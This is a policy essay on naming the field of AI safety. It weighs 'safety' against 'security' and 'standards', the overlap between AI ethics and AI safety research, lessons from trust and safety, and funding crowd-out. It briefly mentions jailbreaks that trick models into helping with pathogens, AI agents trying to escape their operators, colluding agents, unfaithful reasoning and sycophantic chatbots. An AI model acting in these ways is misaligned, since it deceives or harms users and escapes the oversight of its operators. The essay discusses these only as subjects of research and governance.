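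Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to a separate field for catastrophic risk under any name. They point out that two researchers might run nearly the same experiment on a current model, and only the one who already believed in catastrophic risk would present it as work on that risk. Membership in the field would then depend on researchers' beliefs rather than their results. The best reply is that a name can identify a problem without creating a closed community around it, just as cancer and heart disease have separate names but one laboratory can study both.

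"Existential safety" is also too narrow a name for what the institutes do. A pathogen that killed a million people would be a catastrophe but would not threaten humanity's survival. "Catastrophic-risk AI safety" is clumsier but covers both catastrophic and existential risks.

### "Security" or "standards"

The British and American governments have already tried replacing "safety". "Security" would appeal to anyone who wants to end the clash with online safety, because regulators such as Ofcom could keep "safety". The word also suggests expertise in dealing with determined attackers.

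Whether it is accurate depends on what security means. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resisting deliberate attack. It gives an example of how a method that works well against accidents can be useless against an attacker. Alice sends Bob a message, and because noise on the line might garble it, she adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows there was an error. But an attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum to match. To detect an attacker, Alice needs a code made with a key that only she and Bob have.

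Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the world from harm by the system, and security as protecting the system from outside harm. The table applies both definitions to five cases.

| Case | Lin and colleagues | Khlaaf |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a child dangerous advice about dieting | Safety | Safety |
| A model pursues a goal that its developer did not intend | Safety | Safety |
| Someone tricks a model into helping with a pathogen | Security | Security for the trick, safety for the harm |
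| Someone asks an image tool with no safeguards for a fake nude | Unclear | Safety |
| A thief copies a model's files | Security | Security |

Under the intent-based definition, it is unclear whether the fake nude is a safety or a security problem, because the user intends harm but can cause it without attacking the system. Lin and colleagues accept that misuse often falls between the two.

By either definition, "security" is a poor name for the whole of the UK institute's work. It suits the tests of whether safeguards withstand an attacker, but not the research on emotional reliance or most of the research on loss of control. An AI agent trying to escape its operators can be seen as an adversary, which is a good reason to keep agents in closed test environments and watch them closely. But that reasoning doesn't cover the earlier job of training a model not to attempt escape.

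"Security" also creates a new confusion, because many people will take it to mean protecting computers from hackers. "Standards" avoids that and sounds politically neutral, but it describes something an institute produces without indicating what the institute protects people from.

### Naming the harm each time

Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, told Albergotti that people talking about deepfakes should say "deepfakes". His advice could be extended to naming who is at risk and who is responsible for protecting them. Such a description is clear whichever definition of "safety" the reader has in mind.

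Two real sentences show what it involves. The US AI Safety Institute wrote that it "exists to help advance the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". Albergotti described its mandate as stretching from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, so a parent could reasonably have thought it dealt with children's chatbots. For its testing work, it could have written:

> We test whether advanced AI models could help someone attack the public with biological weapons or break into important computer systems. We report what we find to the developer, who is responsible for fixing the model.

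This version commits the institute to something specific, which may be why officials prefer vaguer wording. Privacy would need its own sentence, naming different people at risk and probably a different responsible body.

The second sentence comes from Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*. Vykhrest worked on trust and safety at TikTok and at the games company Rockstar, and is now a research fellow at the French Center for AI Safety. The article complains that "Current AI safety relies heavily on technical expert red-teaming." That could mean either of these:

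> Chatbot developers, who are responsible for protecting children from encouragement to self-harm, rely heavily on technical experts to look for it.

AI developers are responsible for preventing their models from helping an attacker spread disease, and they rely heavily on technical experts to test those models.

The version about children is a serious criticism, because a technical expert may not know how a distressed 14-year-old talks. The version about disease is much weaker, because testers need biologists to judge the answers. Vykhrest was probably thinking mainly of the first kind of problem, since the article goes on to ask for testers with personal experience of the harms.

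Vykhrest also warns that the worst consequences of a technology are usually ones nobody expected, and a list of named harms will miss them. Jeremy Wright defended the UK's duty-of-care approach on similar grounds. But a law can impose a general duty and still be precise about whom it protects and which regulator enforces it. A company's policy can assign a particular team to watch for harms that are not yet on its list.

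Institutes and laws will still need short names, and people will shorten whatever names they are given. The advice is therefore more useful for the text under a title than for the title itself. Writers who follow it will sometimes find that no responsible body exists, as with closed companion chatbots in Britain, and it is better to find this out while drafting than after a child has been harmed.

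### Whether the harms share causes and remedies

The case for one field is strongest if the same research helps with both kinds of harm. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Researchers in both fields worried about models nobody can explain, unreliable tests and weak governance, and both groups studied how to teach a model what people value.

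Some of the overlap is easy to miss because the fields use different words. The study lists emotional over-reliance on AI as an ethics risk and sycophancy as a safety risk. If a companion chatbot agrees with everything a lonely teenager writes, the teenager may come to prefer it to friends who argue back. Training the chatbot to disagree sometimes might help with both problems.

Other concerns barely overlapped. Ethics papers studied working conditions and how people can challenge an automated decision. Safety papers studied AI agents that collude and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. None of the 59 papers that seriously combined the two fields dealt with making models robust against errors and attacks, compared with about 20% of the papers that did not engage with the other field. Researchers may simply not have tried to combine the fields on these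 topics yet.

Remedies can also conflict. One paper in the study noted that methods for reducing toxic speech had made models biased against marginalised groups. Another proved that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Researchers working on the two kinds of harm therefore have a reason to talk even when their remedies differ.

Vykhrest offers five lessons from trust and safety, which are the closest evidence on online safety itself:

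- **Put specialists inside the team.** A company building a companion should employ mental health professionals, not just invite them to test the finished product. Early moderation teams that ignored local culture removed too much in some places and too little in others.
- **Build protections in from the start.** Adding them after launch costs more and works less well.
- **Disclose problems before somebody leaks them.** Meta lost trust when its policy allowing chatbots to have romantic conversations with children became public.
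- **Prepare for harms nobody predicted.** Companies need ways to detect new kinds of harm, respond to them and tell others in the industry.
- **Involve the people most likely to be hurt.** They should help to design the product, and companies should pay them for it.

All five apply almost directly to companion chatbots but transfer less evenly to catastrophic risk. Building in protections early makes sense for a model that might help with a pathogen. Full disclosure is riskier because a published jailbreak helps attackers, and Vykhrest accepts that limit. Learning from incidents works only if people can recover from the first serious one.

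The lesson about sharing information may be the most useful. Social media companies took years to set up a shared database for recognising terrorist content, even though Islamic State had long been posting it. AI developers could agree much sooner to tell one another about universal jailbreaks.

These lessons are a practitioner's judgement, offered without figures to show that companies that followed them caused less harm. Ofcom's finding on children's exposure suggests that the record of online safety is mixed. Vykhrest also observes that the two communities mostly hold separate conversations, so using the same word has not been enough to make them work together.

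The study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh supports the same conclusion, since 95.4% of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field. The figure needs some caution because an AI model did the first classification, and its agreement with the researchers was only moderate until they compared reasons and revised some scores. Many papers also don't need to discuss another field. A paper on mislabelled training data, for example, can be good without mentioning discrimination.

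### Whether a joint campaign gains support

In 2025, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh expected a broader idea of AI safety to bring in more people and funding. They also feared that tying safety to extinction would lead people who doubt that risk to resist safety measures in general. Nelson made a similar political case, pointing out that young people's mental health and fraud against the elderly concern both American parties.

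Critics think the association does more harm than good. Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund accused people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" of confusing the terms on purpose. Yudkowsky suspected bias researchers of broadening the word to end work on extinction. Neither offered evidence of these motives. Krueger thinks the Trump administration and technology companies have used the link with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment and extinction, but is unsure how well this has worked.

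The attendee at the 2024 panel seems to have worried about the wrong group. The censorship charge has since helped push social harms, but not weapons tests, out of official American work on AI safety, so the association appears to have hurt the people who study bias and misinformation more than those who study catastrophe.

Even JD Vance, in his speech against European content rules, accepted the need to protect children from predators. A campaign for child protection and tests of dangerous models would probably keep more conservative support than one that included rules on misinformation, although both could call themselves campaigns for "AI safety".

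Personal hostility may also make a joint campaign difficult. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) writes that Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert, thought the two terms were roughly synonymous until he took a year's leave to work at OpenAI. He then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Open hostility is rare in the research literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found only 32 papers that set out to discredit the other field, and ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to do so. They excluded social media and the main AI safety forums, where people are probably less polite.

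### Whether one kind of work crowds out the other

The 2026 study describes a struggle over funding and attention but does not measure either, and nobody appears to have tested whether money for one kind of harm reduces money for the other. Albergotti argues instead that the US workplace safety agency, which protects workers from physical harm, would struggle if it also had to deal with discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. This is a good reason to have several agencies but a weaker reason to have several words, since "health" covers hospitals and restaurant inspections without anyone expecting one office to run both.

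The limited evidence can be read either way. Albergotti reports that Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its trust and safety team. The move might have buried the group's work or given it more influence over products, and we can't tell which from the number of staff moved. The UK institute kept studying persuasion and emotional reliance after it took a narrower name, so an organization's name does not determine what work it funds.

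A better test would be to compare a large funder's grants before and after it changed its definition of AI safety. If spending on social harms rose and spending on catastrophic risk fell by a similar amount, that would suggest crowding out. If both rose, the broader definition might have attracted new money. Attention is harder to study, because a single death linked to a chatbot can occupy a minister for a week whatever the department calls its work. In the meantime, a funder worried about crowding out can set a minimum budget for each kind of harm.
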